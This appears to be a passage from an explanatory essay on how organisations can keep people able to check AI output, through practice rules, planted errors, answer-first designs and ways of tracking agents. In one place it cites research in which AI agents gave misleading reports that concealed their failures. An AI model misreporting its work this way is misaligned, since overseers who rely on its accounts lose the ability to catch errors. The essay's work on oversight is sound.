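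A firm can measure its checker by having people label a sample of outputs as right or wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often a model judge catches errors and how often it raises false alarms. The estimates can then correct the judge's count of errors:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a judge with an 80 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate flags 17 percent of outputs, the true error rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10 percent. A firm can make this correction without having experts read every output, but it still needs some who can correctly label a sample to measure the judge's two rates. Small samples give imprecise estimates. Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate, measured on only 55 wrong code changes, could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 67 percent.

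Zubeldia and colleagues faced the same problem in their own study, because a panel of three models decided which errors each reviewer had caught. One of the researchers repeated 132 of those decisions by hand, all for one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, he concluded that the panel had wrongly credited a reviewer with catching an error. He could find those mistakes because he could judge the reviews himself. If a firm's experts have lost that skill, they will label some wrong outputs as correct. If the checker misses the same errors, it will seem more accurate than it is.

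## How can people keep the ability to check?

Even a firm with a good AI checker needs people who can judge the checker's work. The best way to preserve that ability depends on why they would fail. Practice helps reviewers who are losing the skill. It does much less for reviewers who could catch an error but defer to the AI, or who have lost track of what an agent has done.

### Rules that require practice

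US law sets a minimum amount of practice for nuclear reactor operators, whose work is heavily automated. *Conditions of licenses*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a licensed power reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to stay active. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming.

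The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or a good enough simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights have always routinely had to requalify in a simulator, and many domestic pilots had to do so during the pandemic.

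These minimums require activity but don't test skill. A reactor operator's shifts count even if the automation works perfectly throughout. Three landings give a pilot no practice at the navigation that Casner's pilots did badly. But Gan and Gan note that reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI output: a minimum amount of checking without the AI, regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the errors that reviewers have to catch instead of on hours. To catch 90 percent of errors while flagging 5 percent of correct outputs, a reviewer needs

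d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) ≈ 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.93.

The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.53, would catch only about 45 percent of errors at that false-alarm rate. Her firm would have to test how much practice would close the gap.

The evidence that practice rules work is indirect. Airline pilots who had flown by hand recently did better in simulator tests, but nobody had assigned them to practice more or less. Gan and Gan also cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. So a trainee lawyer might learn to judge contracts from well-designed exercises, even if the firm's real contracts all start as AI drafts. Gan and Gan caution that somebody has to check, task by task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases found in real work.

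### When a regulator only encouraged practice

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told airlines that a recent analysis had found an increase in manual handling errors. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to emphasize hand-flying in training, because constant use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce the skill. This was only a recommendation, as was the European regulator's bulletin that April, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). In July, an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway at San Francisco after its crew failed to monitor its falling airspeed.

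*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, reports that three years after the alert, the FAA still hadn't found out whether pilots were flying by hand more often. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support this. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers admitted that their pilots rarely or never flew.

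Evaluations didn't reliably measure how well pilots flew by hand. A pilot who evaluated other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Pilots' own accounts weren't reliable either. In Gillen's 2010 study, 80 percent of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group scored below the standard.

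Monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles checking AI output, got even less attention. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots called out to each other. The auditors asked the FAA for metrics airlines could use to evaluate monitoring, and for standards to determine whether pilots get enough manual practice.

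The FAA refused to base training on metrics. It accepted the recommendation about manual practice but said a 2013 training rule already addressed it. That rule requires simulator training for unreliable airspeed readings. Most of Casner's pilots kept flying with that fault until the stall warning went off. But airlines didn't have to comply until 2019, and the FAA didn't explain how it knew the new training would be enough. The auditors left both recommendations open. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the FAA issued another alert in May 2017 urging airlines to encourage manual flying.

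A company that only encourages its staff to keep up their skills should expect the same result. To know whether the encouragement is working, the company needs to record what people do without the AI and test how well they do it.

### Planting errors for people to find

In ordinary work, reviewers often don't find out whether they were right. If a firm plants an error and a reviewer misses it, the firm can tell them the same day.

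*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland that planted bugs in AI-written code. The 917 students wrote prompts asking GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, to solve tasks such as counting the negative numbers in a list. If the model's program was correct, the platform had the same model add a small bug, such as counting each negative number twice. The platform then checked that the program still ran but failed the tests. Students could send another prompt or repair the code themselves. They could seldom finish by prompting alone, because the platform would usually add a bug to the next correct program too.

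Students were more likely to repair planted bugs themselves than errors the model had made on its own. When their first program contained a planted bug, 68 percent started by editing the code, compared with 45 percent when the error was the model's own. Among the students who edited, 92 percent fixed the planted bug without sending another prompt, compared with 63 percent for the model's own errors. The median repair changed 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for one of the model's own errors. The platform planted bugs only in programs that were otherwise correct, so there was less to repair, and these differences don't mean that students learn more from planted bugs.

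The study measured how students behaved during the exercise but not whether they gained lasting skill, because it had no comparison group without planted bugs, no tests before and after, and no later test on new problems. It also measured repair more than detection. The students knew the model was likely to make mistakes, and the platform tested their code and showed them a failing case. A reviewer at work usually has to notice that there is an error before she can repair it. Afterwards, many students said the exercise had helped them understand and debug code, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it did.

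Airport security tests detection more directly. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it. The planted images also make threats less rare, so screeners should miss fewer real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the output of AI agents too, and giving a break, a different task or more training to reviewers who miss them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know their scores matter may also learn to look for the kind of error the company plants and neglect the rest. Before the work goes out, the company also has to remove every planted error that the reviewer missed, or the test itself will cause harm.

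### Making people think before they see the answer

Planted errors can reveal that a reviewer is deferring to the AI, but they don't necessarily stop her from doing so. Ways to discourage deference include having her record her own answer before she sees the AI's, making her wait for the AI's answer, or making her ask for it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions.

The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. People who had to answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who were given the answer with an explanation. But people liked the most effective of these designs least. A company that sells an AI tool therefore has a reason to leave them out, and users who can turn them off probably will.

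In an experiment described earlier, the calculator's four-second pause did not make students more suspicious, so a delay may help only if people use it to think about the problem.

Answering first forces people to think about the problem and gives them an answer to compare with the AI's. But the physicians in the dermatology study still gave up some correct answers even though they answered first. The teachers who scored videos first seldom changed their scores, even where the AI could have improved them. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order helped. They do suggest that a design that makes people more independent can also make them ignore good advice.

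Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's takes longer in some work than in others. A radiologist can note her impression of a scan in seconds, but a lawyer who writes her own memo before reading the AI's saves no time. It would be quicker to list the points the memo has to cover before reading it. The list wouldn't help her catch a wrong number, but it might help her notice an omission, which is hard to spot in a fluent draft.

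### Keeping track of an agent

Neither practice nor answering first helps an engineer whose agent has changed forty files since she last looked. She needs to know what it did, and its own account may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading reports that concealed failures. They also cite a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

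One suggestion is that an agent should finish a logical unit of work before showing its changes, so that a person can judge related changes side by side. A separate check can compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The agent should also stop for approval before actions with serious consequences, and a program should check anything that doesn't need human judgment. These measures leave fewer decisions for the person, which matters because people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention.

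Mitchell and colleagues don't test these measures, and the measures can conflict. With larger units of work, people are interrupted for approval less often, but an early mistake has more time to spread before anyone sees it. The right size probably depends on how easily someone can undo the work. An agent editing a draft, for example, can safely run for longer than one that moves money.

### Cognitive scaffolding

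Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which they collectively call "cognitive scaffolding". Developers would build some of the scaffolding into their tools, and the organizations that use the tools would supply the rest. The last column of the table lists the main failure each group addresses.

| Group | Example | Main failure addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her view before seeing the agent's | Deference |
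| Decision design | The agent presents related changes together | Losing track |
| Behavioral monitoring | The employer plants errors, or watches for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same | Reveals failures but does not cure them |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Lost skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and share long tasks in shifts | Losing track |
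| Role design | Nobody reviews work whose approval would benefit them | Deference |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures, partly because breaks, planted errors and audits still work when a reviewer's judgment is failing. This is sensible, but they offer no evidence on the combination, and some of the measures are new and untried.

They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. They support this with workers' reports of fading attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither shows that people become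 worse at catching errors. Some experts may adapt, but the trials with learners give less reason to expect that students will.

Another objection is that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that using explanations requires the abilities that reliance may weaken, and that a wrong explanation can increase trust. A perfect interface wouldn't help a reviewer who has been approving actions for six hours, or one who never learned the field.

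The last objection is that training will align AI systems so well with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this is unproven, and that training on human approval depends on people approving carefully. If tired reviewers approve plans because they read smoothly, training will reward smooth plans, which is a good reason not to treat approvals as proof of quality. But a weaker version of the objection still holds. Checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare and minor enough, and that may already be true for some tasks.

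### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by noticing anomalies, interpreting the output, staying alert to automation bias and overriding the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

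These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot would generally fall outside both categories.

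Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when the AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they would still be competent if the AI were unavailable. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist in 2028 and never again test her without the AI. The Act has no equivalent of the reactor operator's shifts or annual test.

It is also unclear what overseers need to be competent at. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, written partly in response to Article 14, distinguishes three goals of oversight: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and combining human and AI judgment to do better than either alone. Someone who can shut a system down safely may still be unable to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

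The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox argues that rules should require people to demonstrate that they can override a system, and that employers should provide structured practice without AI, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". The comparison slightly overstates what aviation does, since the FAA had to keep encouraging airlines to let pilots fly without autopilot on ordinary flights. But requiring people to demonstrate the ability would fix the main weakness of the FAA's approach, which was that nobody measured the result.

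### The case against keeping every skill

Practicing without AI reduces output, and the loss grows as the tools improve. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 30 minutes with AI. If a firm does one task in ten by hand, the average task takes 33 minutes, or 10 percent longer than if it always used AI. If AI cuts the task to 6 minutes, the average is 11.4 minutes, or 90 percent longer. A firm might not be able to keep that up for long if its competitors skip practice.

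Human skill also isn't the only safeguard. Gan and Gan point out that an organization may have another independent way to check the work, or be able to delay the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. If so, it may need little or no human skill in reserve. A publisher whose fact-checking tool breaks down can postpone a book for a month, but a hospital can't postpone an emergency scan.

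Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people miss long division, and a lawyer doesn't need to practice finding invented citations if a program can look up every case. Her practice time would be better spent deciding whether a real case supports the argument. An airline with only a few hours for pilot practice might likewise do better to spend more of them on navigation than on hand-flying.

Not everyone in an organization needs the same skills. A firm with 100 lawyers might manage with ten who regularly draft and check contracts without AI, test the firm's AI tools and train the juniors. That would cost far less than keeping up the skills of all 100. But those ten would have to handle the extra work if the AI failed, and the firm would need to start training their replacements years before they retired.
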